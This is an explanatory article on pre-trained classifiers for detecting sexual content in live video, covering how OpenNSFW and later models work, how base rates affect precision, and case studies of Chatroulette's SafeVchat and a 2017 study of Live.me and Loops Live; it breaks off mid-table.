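# Pre-trained classifiers for detecting sexual content in video streams, and how far moderators can rely on them

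## Image classifiers for sexual content and how their errors are counted

An NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier is a program that scores an image for sexual content. Photo hosts, social networks and live-streaming apps run such programs on what their users upload. The score is a number from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the image looks more like the sexual images from which the program learned. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software flags every item that scores above it. Enforcement, such as taking the item down, hiding it or banning the account, is a separate step that may follow automatically, after a moderator has looked, or never.

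Few operators build a classifier from scratch. Many use a pre-trained model, one that someone else has trained and published, without modifying it. Most of these models work on single images, so for video the operator scores only stills taken at fixed intervals, a procedure called frame sampling. It works on both live broadcasts and broadcast replays, the recordings that a platform stores after a stream ends. How far a moderator can trust the resulting flags depends on the model, the rule the platform wants to enforce and, more than most people expect, how rare sexual content is on the platform.

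Platforms automate moderation because they carry more video than people can watch. On an earnings call in May 2017, Cheetah Mobile (2017) said that its live-streaming app, Live.me, carried more than 200,000 hours of live video a day. Watching all of it once at normal speed would take more than 25,000 eight-hour shifts a day. The chief executive, Fu Sheng, told analysts that manual review would take a lot of time and resources and would still leave human error. He said the company had turned to image recognition instead, which had vastly reduced its workload. His prepared remarks included no error rate.

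The volume kept growing. In Streaming Media's *LiveMe Launches Safety Advocate Program to Empower Community Moderators*, the app's head of US operations said it carried 600,000 hours of content a day, with more than 10,000 broadcasts live at any moment. Ten thousand simultaneous broadcasts would yield only 240,000 hours a day, so either the real number was nearer 25,000 or the company counted hours in some other way. Either daily total is too much for human moderators to watch in full.

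### OpenNSFW

*Learning Strategies for Sensitive Content Detection* (Povedano Álvarez, Sandoval Orozco and colleagues, 2023) reviews the oldest automatic method, which looked for skin. Early programs marked the skin-coloured pixels in a picture and used their number and arrangement to determine whether it showed a naked person. Swimming costumes, boxing and sumo caused false alarms, and the method did not work on greyscale pictures. Neural networks, which learn from labelled examples what to look for, gave better results.

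In 2016 Yahoo released one of these networks, OpenNSFW, as an open-source model. The Yahoo engineers Mahadeokar and Pesavento wrote in the release post that they knew of no other open-source model for the task. OpenNSFW is a convolutional neural network, which passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters across the previous layer's output and records where each filter's pattern appears. Early layers pick out edges and colours, and later layers pick out shapes and parts of objects. Yahoo started from ResNet-50, a 50-layer design with shortcut connections that carry a layer's input around the layer, which makes such a deep network easier to train. It then halved the number of filters in every layer, hence the name "thin" ResNet-50.

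Yahoo first trained the network on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, most of them unrelated to sex. This pre-training gave the network general visual skills. The engineers then replaced the last layer, which had one output for each ImageNet category, with a layer that had two outputs, "safe" and "not safe". Next they fine-tuned the whole network on images that editors had labelled as one or the other. The new layer learned at five times the rate of the rest because it alone was starting from scratch. During training the software resized each image to 256 by 256 pixels, cropped a random 224-by-224 square from it and sometimes flipped it left to right, so that the network would not memorise particular pictures.

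When someone runs the finished model, the two outputs, call them *a* for "not safe" and *b* for "safe", become a score by way of the exponential function:

score = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The score for sexual content always lies between 0 and 1, and the score for "safe" is 1 minus that number. The model has no third category for an image that is neither, or whose content is unclear, so even a blurred frame of a ceiling gets a score.

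Mahadeokar and Pesavento compared six network designs and found that those which did better on ImageNet also did better at spotting pornography after fine-tuning. They published the thin ResNet-50 as a compromise between accuracy and computing demands. It takes up about 23 megabytes and scores an image in under half a second on an ordinary processor. Wolfram's page for a repackaged copy, *Yahoo Open NSFW Model V1*, lists 5,944,514 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In *Adult content in Social Live Streaming Services*, Lykousas, Gómez and Patsakis (2018) sampled Live.me replays at one still every three seconds. At that rate, Live.me's 200,000 hours of video would produce 240 million images, which fewer than 1,400 processors could score in a day.

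Yahoo's model covers only pornographic photographs, and the release post excludes sketches, cartoons, text and images of violence. Yahoo gave no guarantee of accuracy. It withheld the training images "due to the nature of the data", along with other details of the set, and The Register's *Yahoo! couldn't! detect! hackers! in! its! network! but! can! spot! NSFW! smut!* remarked that developers would have to collect explicit pictures of their own. Yahoo published a graph of error rates but warned that they applied to its private evaluation set. It suggested treating scores below 0.2 as probably safe and scores above 0.8 as very probably pornographic. It also told developers to test the model on their own images to choose a threshold, since they would not otherwise know its error rate on those images.

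OpenNSFW can give the same image different scores depending on how the image is prepared and which software runs the model. Yahoo has stopped work on the model, and many people now run it through *Open-NSFW 2*, a maintained copy for newer software. According to its documentation, the original code shrank each image, saved it as a JPEG file in memory, loaded it again, cropped the centre and shifted the colour values. The developer calls the JPEG step "mysterious" but reports that it makes a real difference. A simpler preparation changes the scores, and so does running the model on PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks. A threshold tuned on one version may therefore be wrong for another. *Sensitive Image Classification by Vision Transformers* (2024) describes OpenNSFW as the most representative detector of its type and adds that the design of its scores and thresholds has held back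 wider use.

Later classifiers are built in much the same way, but with different training data or network designs. NudeNet, a popular free model, is also a ResNet-50. According to *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), its developers pre-trained it on 160,000 images that Yahoo's OpenNSFW had labelled automatically, so it may have learned some of that model's mistakes. They then fine-tuned it on their own data and reported 94.7 percent accuracy on 2,000 of their own images. The image company Freepik has published a more recent detector, which *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses to grade computer-generated pictures. This detector uses a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other, instead of a convolutional network. It returns one of four grades (neutral, low, medium, high), while OpenNSFW has two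 classes.

### CLIP embeddings and multimodal models

A second family of classifiers builds on CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained them together on captioned pictures until a picture and its caption produced similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. An image's embedding summarises what the image shows, so a developer can train a very small classifier on the embeddings of labelled images, as LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets, did for its safety detector. An operator can also use CLIP without further training by writing a phrase for each category, and the software then assigns the image to the phrase with the most similar embedding. Similarity is not a probability, so there is no natural cut-off. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) addresses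 this by adding the neutral phrase "an image" as a point of comparison for the phrases describing its three NSFW themes. LAION had earlier used CLIP to mark the pictures in its LAION-400M collection as "UNLIKELY", "UNSURE" or "NSFW", accepting extra false alarms in order to miss less. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) nevertheless reports repeated encounters with sexual imagery in response to ordinary search words such as "Nun" and "Latina", and concludes that the mark is unreliable as a filter.

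The newest family is multimodal models, which are large language models that also take images or video as input. An operator turns one into a classifier by asking it a question. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* asks whether the image shows a given theme, and uses the probability that the model gives to the answer "Yes" as the score. An image counts as NSFW if its score for any one theme passes the threshold. Asking about several themes catches more sexual content, but it also gives a harmless image more chances to be wrongly flagged. The main advantage of these models is that a platform can change its rule by rewriting the question, whereas OpenNSFW would need new training images. The drawback is their size. *KidsNanny* (2026), which compares detectors for child-safety software, includes Google's ShieldGemma-2 with 4 billion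 parameters and LlavaGuard with 7 billion, while OpenNSFW has fewer than 6 million.

### Nudity, pornography and suggestive content

Someone has to decide what each of these models should detect, and "sexual content" can mean nudity, pornography or suggestive content. Nudity depends on which parts of the body are visible. Pornography depicts sexual acts or displays the body for arousal, sometimes with most of the clothes on. Suggestive content has a sexual tone because of pose, clothing or camera angle, without being nude or explicit. For example, a video of a mother breastfeeding can contain nudity without being pornographic, a couple having sex under a blanket can be pornographic without visible nudity, and a dancer in underwear can be suggestive without being either.

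Developers define sexual content differently. OpenNSFW is designed to detect pornography, and NudeNet nudity. *On-Device Content Moderation* (2021) puts semi-nude images in a separate class, on the grounds that much of the world's population also considers them unsuitable. *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (2023) tested a model trained on one image collection on two others. This required tables to convert the model's labels into those of the other collections, and each conversion involved a judgment about what counts as sexual.

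Platforms have the same difficulty, with more at stake. Twitch, the live-streaming site best known for video games, has rewritten its rules many times. At the end of 2025, its *Community Guidelines* had separate sections on sexual content, adult nudity and attire. The nudity section banned exposed genitals, real or fictional, and female-presenting nipples except during breastfeeding. The section on sexual content banned sex acts, including implied ones, and extended camera focus on clothed breasts, groin or buttocks. The attire rules depended on the setting. A streamer could wear a bikini beside a pool or in a hot tub, even an empty one, if the broadcast was filed under "Pools, Hot Tubs, and Beaches". The same bikini in a bedroom broke the rules even under that heading. The guidelines allowed a nude statue in a city square, and some sexual themes behind a warning label.

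An image classifier cannot apply most of this, because a single still does not show the category, the label or how long the camera lingered. Some developers train a model to use the setting as a clue. According to an LSE (2019) blog post, the live-streaming app Yubo needed to separate underwear from swimsuits, so it trained its algorithms to look for sand, water or a swimming pool. This is sensible, but it presumably fails when someone wears a swimsuit at home.

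The soundness of the rules is also disputed. In *Obscene, pornographic, or otherwise objectionable* (2020), Ruberg, a scholar of games and digital media, closely read Twitch's policy documents as they stood in 2019 and found no concrete definition of sexual content. The guidelines prohibited "sexually suggestive" content without giving an example, and appealed to common sense. Ruberg argues that this vague wording leaves the decision to moderators and to the viewers who report streams, whose common sense tends to treat women's bodies as sexual. Ruberg also pointed to a double standard, in which a streamer could show the strip club in *Grand Theft Auto V* but could not dress like the women in it.

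Twitch has since answered part of this by naming the body parts that streamers must cover and giving examples of what is and is not allowed. A milder double standard remains, since video-game characters are exempt from the attire rules and the coverage rules still differ for people who present as women. The dispute also matters for testing classifiers. Testers count a classifier's errors by comparing its output with ground truth, a set of labels made by people applying a rule. If the rule is vague, two careful labellers will disagree, and some of the classifier's "errors" will be disagreements about the rule.

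### Four kinds of outcome

With a rule and a set of labels in hand, each item that a detector examines ends up in one of four groups. A true positive (TP) breaks the rule and gets a flag. A false positive (FP) is harmless and gets a flag anyway. A false negative (FN) breaks the rule and slips through, and a true negative (TN) is harmless and left alone. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

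- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really break the rule
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of rule-breaking items that get a flag
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that get a flag
- prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all items that break the rule

The false-positive rate is the number of harmless items flagged divided by all harmless items, of which a platform has an enormous number. People often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, which is the number of harmless items flagged divided by all flags, or 1 minus precision.

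When sexual content is rare, a detector with high recall and a low false-positive rate can still be wrong about most of the broadcasts it flags. Suppose a platform carries 1,000,000 broadcasts, of which 2,500 (0.25 percent) are sexual, and its detector has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate. The detector flags 2,250 of the sexual broadcasts and misses 250. It also flags 9,975 of the 997,500 harmless ones. Only 2,250 of its 12,225 flags are correct, a precision of about 18 percent.

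Now suppose that the developer had tested the same detector on a collection that was half sexual and half harmless, with 500 images of each. It would have flagged 450 of the sexual images and 5 of the harmless ones, a precision of 99 percent. The detector is identical in both cases, and only the mixture has changed. Writing *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *p* for prevalence, the relation is:

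precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

As *p* shrinks, the first term in the denominator shrinks with it, while the second stays close to *f*. With recall at 90 percent and the false-positive rate at 1 percent, a million broadcasts give these results:

| Prevalence | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
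| 0.25% | 2,250 | 9,975 | 18.4% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |

The lower rows are the realistic ones for a general-purpose app. Lykousas and colleagues labelled 0.24 percent of the Live.me accounts in their sample as producers of adult content, and Yubo said that between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of its users uploaded a suggestive profile photo on a given day.

Low prevalence also makes accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, nearly useless. The detector in the example classifies 98.98 percent of the broadcasts correctly, while a program that never flags anything would classify 99.75 percent correctly. Yubo reported 95 percent accuracy for nudity, but nobody can tell whether that is good without knowing the make-up of the test set.

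The F1 score, which research papers often report, has a similar weakness. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so it varies with prevalence, as precision does. The example detector has an F1 of 94 percent on the half-and-half test set and 31 percent on the platform. Smaller differences between tests also matter. ShieldGemma-2's developers reported an F1 of 64.2 percent on the sexual images of a benchmark called UnsafeBench, while *KidsNanny* gives 76.68 percent for the same model on the same benchmark. *KidsNanny* lists the threshold, the wording of the prompt and the selection of test images as possible reasons for the gap.

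The meaning of a single score also depends on prevalence. Suppose a model's scores are calibrated on a collection in which half the images are sexual, so that nine in ten of the images it scores at 0.9 are sexual, or odds of 9 to 1. On a platform where 0.25 percent of images are sexual, multiplying those odds by 0.0025/0.9975 brings the chance that an image scored at 0.9 is sexual down to about 2 percent, assuming that the sexual and harmless images each look like those in the collection. Making this correction for OpenNSFW would require knowing the proportion of sexual images in its training set, which Yahoo did not disclose.

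### Moving the threshold

An operator can improve on 18 percent precision by raising the threshold, but the detector will then flag fewer sexual broadcasts as well as fewer harmless ones. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false-positive rate to 0.05 percent and recall to 60 percent. The detector would flag 1,500 sexual broadcasts and about 500 harmless ones, so precision would rise to 75 percent, but it would miss 1,000 sexual broadcasts instead of 250. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve, which Yahoo told developers to draw from their own data. Changing the threshold only selects a different point on this curve, and shifting the curve itself takes a better model.

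The best operating point depends on what happens after a flag. Precision of 18% would be too low to justify automatic bans, but it is very useful for a queue that people check, because about one in five or six flagged broadcasts is sexual, compared with one in 400 broadcasts opened at random. Twitch says that its staff manually review and issue every penalty for sexual content.

Suppose a platform wanted to act on flags alone, with 90 percent precision and 90 percent recall at a prevalence of 0.25 percent. By the formula, it would need a detector with a false-positive rate of about 0.025 percent, or one harmless broadcast in 4,000. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a detector makes no mistakes on *n* harmless items, one can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that a detector meets the requirement would therefore take a test of about 12,000 harmless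 items without a false alarm. The UnsafeBench comparison in *KidsNanny* used 1,054 images, and NudeNet's developers used 2,000. Tests of that size can rank models, but they are too small to show that any of them is safe to use for automatic bans.

The error rates above are per broadcast, but the models score still images. An hour of video sampled every three seconds gives 1,200 images. If the operator flags a broadcast whenever any image passes the threshold, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per image would put a flag on 70 percent of harmless hour-long broadcasts, assuming the errors were independent. The true figure would be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and one awkward camera angle may produce a whole run of high scores, but it cannot be calculated from the per-image rate. By default, *Open-NSFW 2* averages the scores of eight consecutive frames, which reduces the effect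 of a single odd frame but can also dilute a very brief exposure. A platform that wants to know its error rate for broadcasts has to label whole broadcasts and count the errors.

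## Chatroulette, 2010–2011: a website filter tried on webcam images

Nudity was a problem in live video years before Yahoo released OpenNSFW. Chatroulette, a website that Andrey Ternovskiy launched in late 2009 at the age of 17, paired strangers at random for video chats. Users needed no account and could click "Next" to switch to another stranger. Many men used the site to expose themselves. According to Vice, an analytics firm estimated in 2010 that 13 percent of sessions contained something explicit, but the firm never disclosed its method.

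Xing, Liang and colleagues (2011), in *SafeVchat*, cite an estimate that Chatroulette had 6.3 million visitors in July 2010. From observing the site on a typical Saturday night, they judged that as many as 20 to 30 percent of users were minors. Chatroulette's main defence was a "Report" button that sent a screenshot of the reported person to paid reviewers. Xing and colleagues found that users did not report every offender, and that pranksters reported people who had done nothing wrong. With Ternovskiy's help, they set out to build a program that could check every user.

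### The screenshots and the labels

Ternovskiy supplied screenshots of 20,000 users, each 320 by 240 pixels. Chatroulette had taken screenshots of all its users at about the same time and then picked 20,000 at random, so the sample represented the site fairly, including its proportion of offenders. Few test sets in this field are this representative. However, the sample covered a single moment, so it could not show whether a detector would work as well a year later.

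The researchers labelled users as offensive if they broadcast obscene content or pornographic advertisements, or deliberately showed a bare chest without a face. Users counted as normal if they stayed fully clothed, covered the webcam, pointed it at the ceiling or played a prepared video. A shirtless man with his face in view fits neither definition. Because a bare chest counted as offensive only when no face was visible, the labels somewhat favour detectors that search for faces.

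### PicBlock on 1,000 webcam images

Xing and colleagues first tried PicBlock 4.2.3, a commercial filter for pornographic pictures on websites, where they describe it as usually very accurate. On 1,000 images drawn at random from the Chatroulette set, its precision was 0.253 and its recall 0.390. For every 100 offenders, it flagged 39, along with about 115 harmless users.

This is domain shift, a loss of accuracy when a detector is used on images unlike those it was built or tested on. Xing and colleagues don't report PicBlock's accuracy on websites, so the size of the drop is unknown, but they explain why webcam images were harder. Pictures on pornographic websites tend to be well lit and show a lot of skin. Chatroulette's users sat in dim rooms with shadows and lamps behind them, and their cameras differed greatly in quality. Their skin tones also varied widely, and PicBlock relied partly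 on skin colour. It could mistake a yellowish sofa or wall for skin, and it might miss an offender who exposed only the genitals and otherwise stayed dressed, because too little skin showed.

Webcam images also lacked the surrounding text that PicBlock could analyse on websites, so it had only the images to work with. Chatroulette's server could not read the users' typed messages either, because they passed directly from one user's computer to the other's.

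### How SafeVchat scored a user

Video travelled directly between users, and the server had the capacity to collect only occasional stills. The researchers' detector, SafeVchat, used three screenshots of each user, taken ten seconds apart. It first set aside users sitting in the dark and sent them a warning. For the rest, it combined a measure of bare skin with signs of a face or upper body in the picture.

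To measure skin, SafeVchat first detected movement by comparing successive screenshots tile by tile and marking the tiles whose brightness had changed. The moving part of the picture is usually the part that matters, which is a head or hand for most users and an exposed body part for an offender. The program then searched that region for skin. Lamps and the glow of a computer screen can make skin look pink, brown, blue or even green on a webcam, so it used three colour ranges. The researchers drew one range from skin they had marked by hand in pictures of offenders, who were often poorly lit.

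Next, SafeVchat divided the area of skin by the area of the moving region. If it had found a face, it counted only the skin below the jaw. In the paper's example, the ratio was 0.143 for a normal user and 0.941 for an offender. A logistic regression then combined the ratios from the three colour ranges into a single probability of misbehaviour. With the coefficients in the paper, a user with average ratios gets a probability of 0.32, and a user one standard deviation above average on all three gets 0.61.

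Detecting skin alone was not enough, because someone in a beige shirt can look undressed. Xing and colleagues had noticed that offenders usually hid their faces to avoid recognition, and that a webcam rarely showed both a face and the lower body unless it was far away. So they added five ready-made detectors from OpenCV, a free image-processing library, for the face, eyes, nose, mouth and upper body, each giving a yes-or-no result.

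To merge these answers with the skin probability they used Dempster–Shafer theory, a method of combining evidence that allows a source to be partly undecided. Each source distributes a total weight of 1 among "normal", "misbehaving" and "either". In the paper's example, the face detector finds a face, and it is right 95 percent of the time when it does so. It therefore puts 0.95 on "normal" and 0.05 on "either". The skin detector puts 0.87 on "normal" and 0.13 on "misbehaving". The method multiplies every pair of weights:

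| | Skin: normal (0.87) | Skin: misbehaving (0.13) |
|---|---|---|
| **Face: normal (0.95)** | normal, 0.8265 | contradiction, 0.1235 |
| **Face: either (0.05)** | normal, 0.0435 | misbehaving, 0.0065 |

It then discards the contradictory pair and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

belief that the user is normal = (0.8265 + 0.0435) / (1 − 0.1235) = 0.9926

The remaining 0.0074 is the belief that the user is misbehaving.

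The method is heavily biased towards judging users normal. If the skin detector had put 0.87 on "misbehaving" and 0.13 on "normal", the same calculation would still give a belief of 0.75 that the user is normal, so a single detected face outweighs strong evidence of bare skin. A missing face never counts against a user, because the face and body detectors can put weight only on "normal" or "either". They put some on "normal" even when they find nothing. In the researchers' measurements, the face detector contributed 0.984 when it found a face and 0.327 when it did not. With the measured values for all five detectors, a user still comes out at about 0.64 for normal when none of the five finds anything and the skin detector gives 0.87 for misbehaving.

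That 0.64 is not a real probability, because Dempster's rule assumes that the sources are independent, and a hand that hides the mouth often hides the nose as well. As with OpenNSFW, an operator would have to use labelled images to choose the threshold.

### Keeping the most innocent frame

For each of the three screenshots, SafeVchat calculated a belief that the user was normal, and it kept the highest. Xing and colleagues illustrate the reason with a man who is smoking. Smoke hides his face in the first screenshot and his hand covers his mouth in the first two, but the detectors find his features in the third, and that one clear view is enough to classify him as normal.

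The rule lowers false positives because it flags a user only if all three screenshots look suspicious. If each screenshot of a harmless user had a 10 percent chance of looking suspicious and the errors were independent, all three would look suspicious once in a thousand times. The true gain is smaller because the errors are not independent. A badly placed lamp, for example, affects every screenshot. The rule may also miss an offender whose face appears in one of the three screenshots. Xing and colleagues accepted this, reporting that the rule greatly reduced false positives and kept false negatives at a reasonable level. It suited a site whose offenders hid their faces. The opposite rule, which judges a user by the most suspicious frame, raises the chance of flagging a harmless user with each additional frame.

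### Precision, cost and human review

For the main test, the researchers removed dark and static images, which left about 15,000 users, and split those users at random into equal halves for training and testing. SafeVchat's precision in finding offenders stayed at about 0.7 for recall from 0.5 to 1.0. PicBlock and the skin detector used alone both did much worse on the same test images.

Precision barely changed as recall rose, so the only drawback of catching more offenders was the extra time reviewers needed. With 100 offenders on the site, a setting with recall of 0.5 would produce about 71 flags, 21 of them wrong. A setting that caught nearly all the offenders would produce about 143 flags, 43 of them wrong. Many of the people wrongly flagged wore skin-coloured clothes and had faces that the detectors had missed.

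Xing and colleagues designed SafeVchat to send flagged users to paid human reviewers, not to ban them automatically. The paper treats precision mainly as a question of money, since every false alarm meant paying someone to look at a harmless picture. Missed offenders drove adults away from the site and exposed minors to sexual images.

The precision of 0.7 depends on how common offenders were among the test users. If they made up about 15 percent, in line with the analytics firm's estimate for the site, the same detector would have a precision of about 3 percent on a platform where 0.25 percent of broadcasts were sexual.

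Speed was a more immediate obstacle. SafeVchat took an average of 878 milliseconds to process one user's three screenshots, and about 30,000 people were online at any time. One copy of the program would need more than seven hours to check everyone once. Checking everyone once a minute would take about 440 copies running in parallel.

The group's next two papers tried to reduce this computation. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient misbehaving user detection in online video chat services*, split the analysis into stages and dropped easy images early, so the slow steps ran only on difficult ones. Xing, Liang and colleagues (2012), in *Scalable misbehavior detection in online video chat services*, introduced EMeralD, a system they found needed less computation and was more accurate on Chatroulette data.

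Chatroulette later used a classifier that combined all three designs. It searched first for a large face or several faces, then for a pair of eyes, then for an upper body, and stopped as soon as it found a convincing sign of a normal user. Chatroulette reported that this cut the number of servers it needed from more than 100 to just over 30.

### The same classifier on phones

In 2014 Tian, Rafiq and colleagues tested Chatroulette's classifier on people chatting by phone in *Multi-modal Fusion for Flasher Detection in a Mobile Video Chat Application*. Their Android app connected to Omegle, another random video chat service, and collected stills with the users' consent. Two people labelled the images and met to settle disagreements. The test set contained 348 sessions with nudity and 357 without. At its best setting, the classifier was right 63 percent of the time, compared with about half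 for guessing.

The main assumption, that a missing face is suspicious, had broken down on phones. A desktop webcam stays where its owner put it, usually facing a chair, but people carry phones around and point them at curtains, dolls or bathroom walls. The group's earlier research had found that nearly 40 percent of mobile users showed no person at all. Some cheap phones had no front camera, and other phones were held so close to the face that the eyes were further apart in the picture than the classifier's rules allowed. When Tian and colleagues classified the phone images by faces alone, they caught 99 percent of offenders but also flagged about 80 percent of harmless users.

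Even the 63 percent figure overstates the classifier's performance, because it was measured on a balanced set. Among the sessions the researchers labelled before balancing, harmless ones outnumbered offending ones by about four to one. At that ratio, the measured recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 28 percent, close to PicBlock's result on webcams. Adding the phone's motion sensor data, the choice of front or back camera, and sound raised accuracy to 82 percent. The motion sensor data and camera choice alone did better than any image-only classifier.

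A statistical model that weighed the confidence of four stills per session reached 85.9 percent accuracy, against 81.5 percent for the first still alone. Two simpler rules for combining the four stills did slightly worse than the first still alone. Clearing a user after one innocent still gave 80.7 percent, and flagging a user after one suspicious still gave 78.0 percent. These figures come from the balanced test set, where a false alarm counts as much as a miss, so they understate the value of the innocent-still rule on a real service, where most users are harmless.

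### Chatroulette's later moderation

Human moderators remained part of the system. According to Vice, Ternovskiy told the broadcaster CBC that 100 of them reviewed webcams and banned offenders. Vice also reports that the 2011 system filtered out nearly 60 percent of offensive material and advertisements, but *SafeVchat* contains no such figure.

In June 2020, as the pandemic brought new users, Chatroulette hired Hive, a company that sells automated moderation. Hive Moderation's *Case Study* credits its software with closing more than 1.5 million unsafe streams a month and reducing inappropriate content by more than 95 percent within three months. It is a vendor's advertisement and doesn't explain how Hive measured the reduction or how many of the closed streams were harmless. Chatroulette itself estimated that a little over 3 percent of monthly interactions were explicit, according to Techdirt's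 *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021). If that was what remained after a 95 percent reduction, more than 60 percent of interactions must have been explicit before, which seems inconsistent with the 13 percent estimated in 2010. Hive's figure and Chatroulette's probably measure different things.

In Gizmodo's *Chatroulette Was Supposed to Be Filthy*, the reporter describes trying the site's filtered channel some months after Hive started and still quickly meeting several naked men. Traffic had begun to rise in February 2020, before Hive's arrival, so the growth is poor evidence that the filter worked.

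Ternovskiy distrusted automated detection. About twelve years after the launch, he told Vice that it was "such a scam", because there were endless ways to be offensive and people found ways around the filters. By then the site required users to log in and checked for a face before letting them chat. He also paid seven freelancers to pose as ordinary users for an hour at a time and count how much sexual content they met, without reporting or banning anyone. Their counts let him estimate how common such content was without relying on the detector, which missed some offenders.

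## Live.me and Loops Live, 2017: scoring broadcast replays with OpenNSFW

During 2017, Lykousas and colleagues collected accounts and broadcast replays from two live-streaming apps, Live.me and Loops Live. They scored the replays with Yahoo's OpenNSFW and compared the high-scoring accounts with those the companies had banned. They did this from outside the companies, whereas Xing and colleagues had built their detector with the help of Chatroulette's owner, for him to use. To the knowledge of Lykousas and colleagues, nobody had measured sexual behaviour on live-streaming services before.

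### Two apps and their rules

Both apps ran only on phones. Users broadcast live video of whatever they liked, and viewers responded with chat messages, "likes" and virtual gifts they had bought. Broadcasters with enough gifts could exchange them for money. Each app showed all its active broadcasts on one public list and promoted the popular ones, based partly on their numbers of viewers, messages and gifts. Anyone could follow anyone else without asking.

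The written rules were nearly identical. Both companies forbade sexual content that promoted sexual activity, exploitation or assault, along with violence, bullying, hate speech, on-screen drug use and prank calls to emergency services. However, Live.me required users to be 18, while Loops Live admitted them from 13.

Users of either app could report a broadcaster. Live.me also employed moderators around the world who answered reports at all hours and could suspend or ban an account immediately. Lykousas and colleagues describe a system of user reports and human reviewers, although Live.me's owner had told investors that image recognition now did much of the moderation. Many users complained in app reviews that they saw the rules broken all the time.

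### Finding the accounts

No open-source program existed for reading data from either service, so the researchers worked out how the apps communicated with their servers. They placed a proxy, a computer that relays traffic, between a phone and the internet, and installed their own security certificate on the phone. The proxy could then pose as the server to the app and as the app to the server, so the researchers could decrypt and log the traffic. From the logs they learned which requests returned user profiles, lists of followers, search results and replay files, and then sent such requests themselves.

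The researchers wanted the part of each network where sexual content was concentrated, which a random sample of users would mostly have missed. They began with seed accounts that had a pornographic term in the username, had broadcast at least once, and had been banned by the company. The terms came from a list of 5,283 search words from professional pornographic sites, which earlier studies of Tumblr and Flickr had also used. Both companies deactivated banned accounts but kept their past activity, so the researchers could still collect it. They found 390 seeds on Live.me and 47 on Loops Live.

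From each seed account, the crawler collected everyone who followed the seed or whom the seed followed, then everyone linked to those accounts in either direction. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers left out second-step accounts reached through someone with more than 10,000 connections. They repeated the crawl about once a week from January to November 2017.

The crawl reached 2,942,407 accounts with 37.4 million follow links on Live.me, and 273,177 accounts with 1.2 million follow links on Loops Live. Lykousas and colleagues estimated from installation numbers that they had covered 6 to 15 percent of Live.me and 5 to 27 percent of Loops Live.

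Live.me had banned 142,345 of the accounts in the sample, or 4.8 percent, while Loops Live had banned only 114, or 0.04 percent. Neither company's data included the reason for a ban, which could have been broadcasting sex, a football match or a prank call. The researchers therefore had to look at the replays to find out which accounts had broadcast sexual content.

### From frames to accounts

The program took one frame from each replay every three seconds, and OpenNSFW scored it. Of all the scores in a replay, the researchers kept only the highest. At the end of the eleven months they did the same for each account, keeping the highest score among its replays:

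account score = max over the account's replays of (max over the replay's frames of the frame score)

An account's score is therefore the score of the most suspicious frame that the researchers collected from it. Someone with ten hour-long replays would have about 12,000 scored frames, but only one would determine the account's score. SafeVchat instead kept each Chatroulette user's least suspicious screenshot.

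Taking the maximum score works well for finding brief exposure. If a broadcaster undresses for ten seconds in an hour-long stream, three or four frames out of 1,200 will show it. Those frames would barely change the average score, but a single high score among them would raise the maximum.

The researchers gave a score of 0 to accounts for which they had no replays. Many users only watched, and others had deleted their replays before the next weekly crawl. The crawler also missed broadcasts that were live while it was running, unless they later appeared as replays.

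Only about 0.4 percent of all accounts scored above 0.5. The seeds scored much higher, starting at 0.5 on Live.me and at around 0.8 on Loops Live. Lykousas and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifier's scores largely matched their choice of seeds.

### The thresholds of 0.82 and 0.93

Yahoo advised choosing a threshold using labelled images, but Lykousas and colleagues had none. They did know which accounts the companies had banned, so they compared the scores of banned and unbanned accounts and set the threshold by a Bayesian decision rule, a standard way of separating two overlapping groups.

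The rule asks which group an account with a given score *s* more plausibly belongs to. Write p(*s* | banned) for how common that score is among banned accounts, p(*s* | unbanned) for how common it is among the others, and *w* for the weight given to each group. An account falls on the banned side if:

w(banned) × p(*s* | banned) > w(unbanned) × p(*s* | unbanned)

The threshold is the score at which the two sides are equal. For example, if 2 percent of banned accounts and 0.1 percent of unbanned ones scored close to 0.9, an account scoring 0.9 would fall clearly on the banned side with equal weights.

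Lykousas and colleagues don't state their weights, which matter a great deal when one group is much larger than the other. The usual choice is each group's share of all accounts. On Live.me, those weights would have put the threshold at a point above which most accounts were banned, but fewer than half of the accounts above the actual threshold were. Lykousas and colleagues must therefore have given banned accounts more weight than their share of the total.

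The procedure gave thresholds of 0.82 for Live.me and 0.93 for Loops Live. Both are higher than 0.8, the score above which Yahoo considered an image very probably pornographic. The researchers labelled every account above its app's threshold a producer of adult content and checked frames from 150 of these accounts by hand.

On Live.me, 228 of the 390 seed accounts passed the threshold, as did 33 of the 47 on Loops Live, although every seed account had a pornographic username and had been banned. Lykousas and colleagues suggest that the companies had banned some of the others for different offences, and that OpenNSFW had scored the sexual content broadcast by the rest too low.

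### What the comparison with the bans showed

The researchers classed an account as a consumer if it followed at least two producers, reasoning that a user might follow one by chance but was much less likely to follow two. Eleven accounts met the definitions of both producer and consumer, and the researchers counted them as producers. They labelled all remaining accounts "normal".

| Group | Live.me accounts | Banned by Live.me | Loops Live accounts | Banned by Loops Live |
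|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | 7,135 | 3,109 (43.5%) | 92 | 89 (96.7%) |
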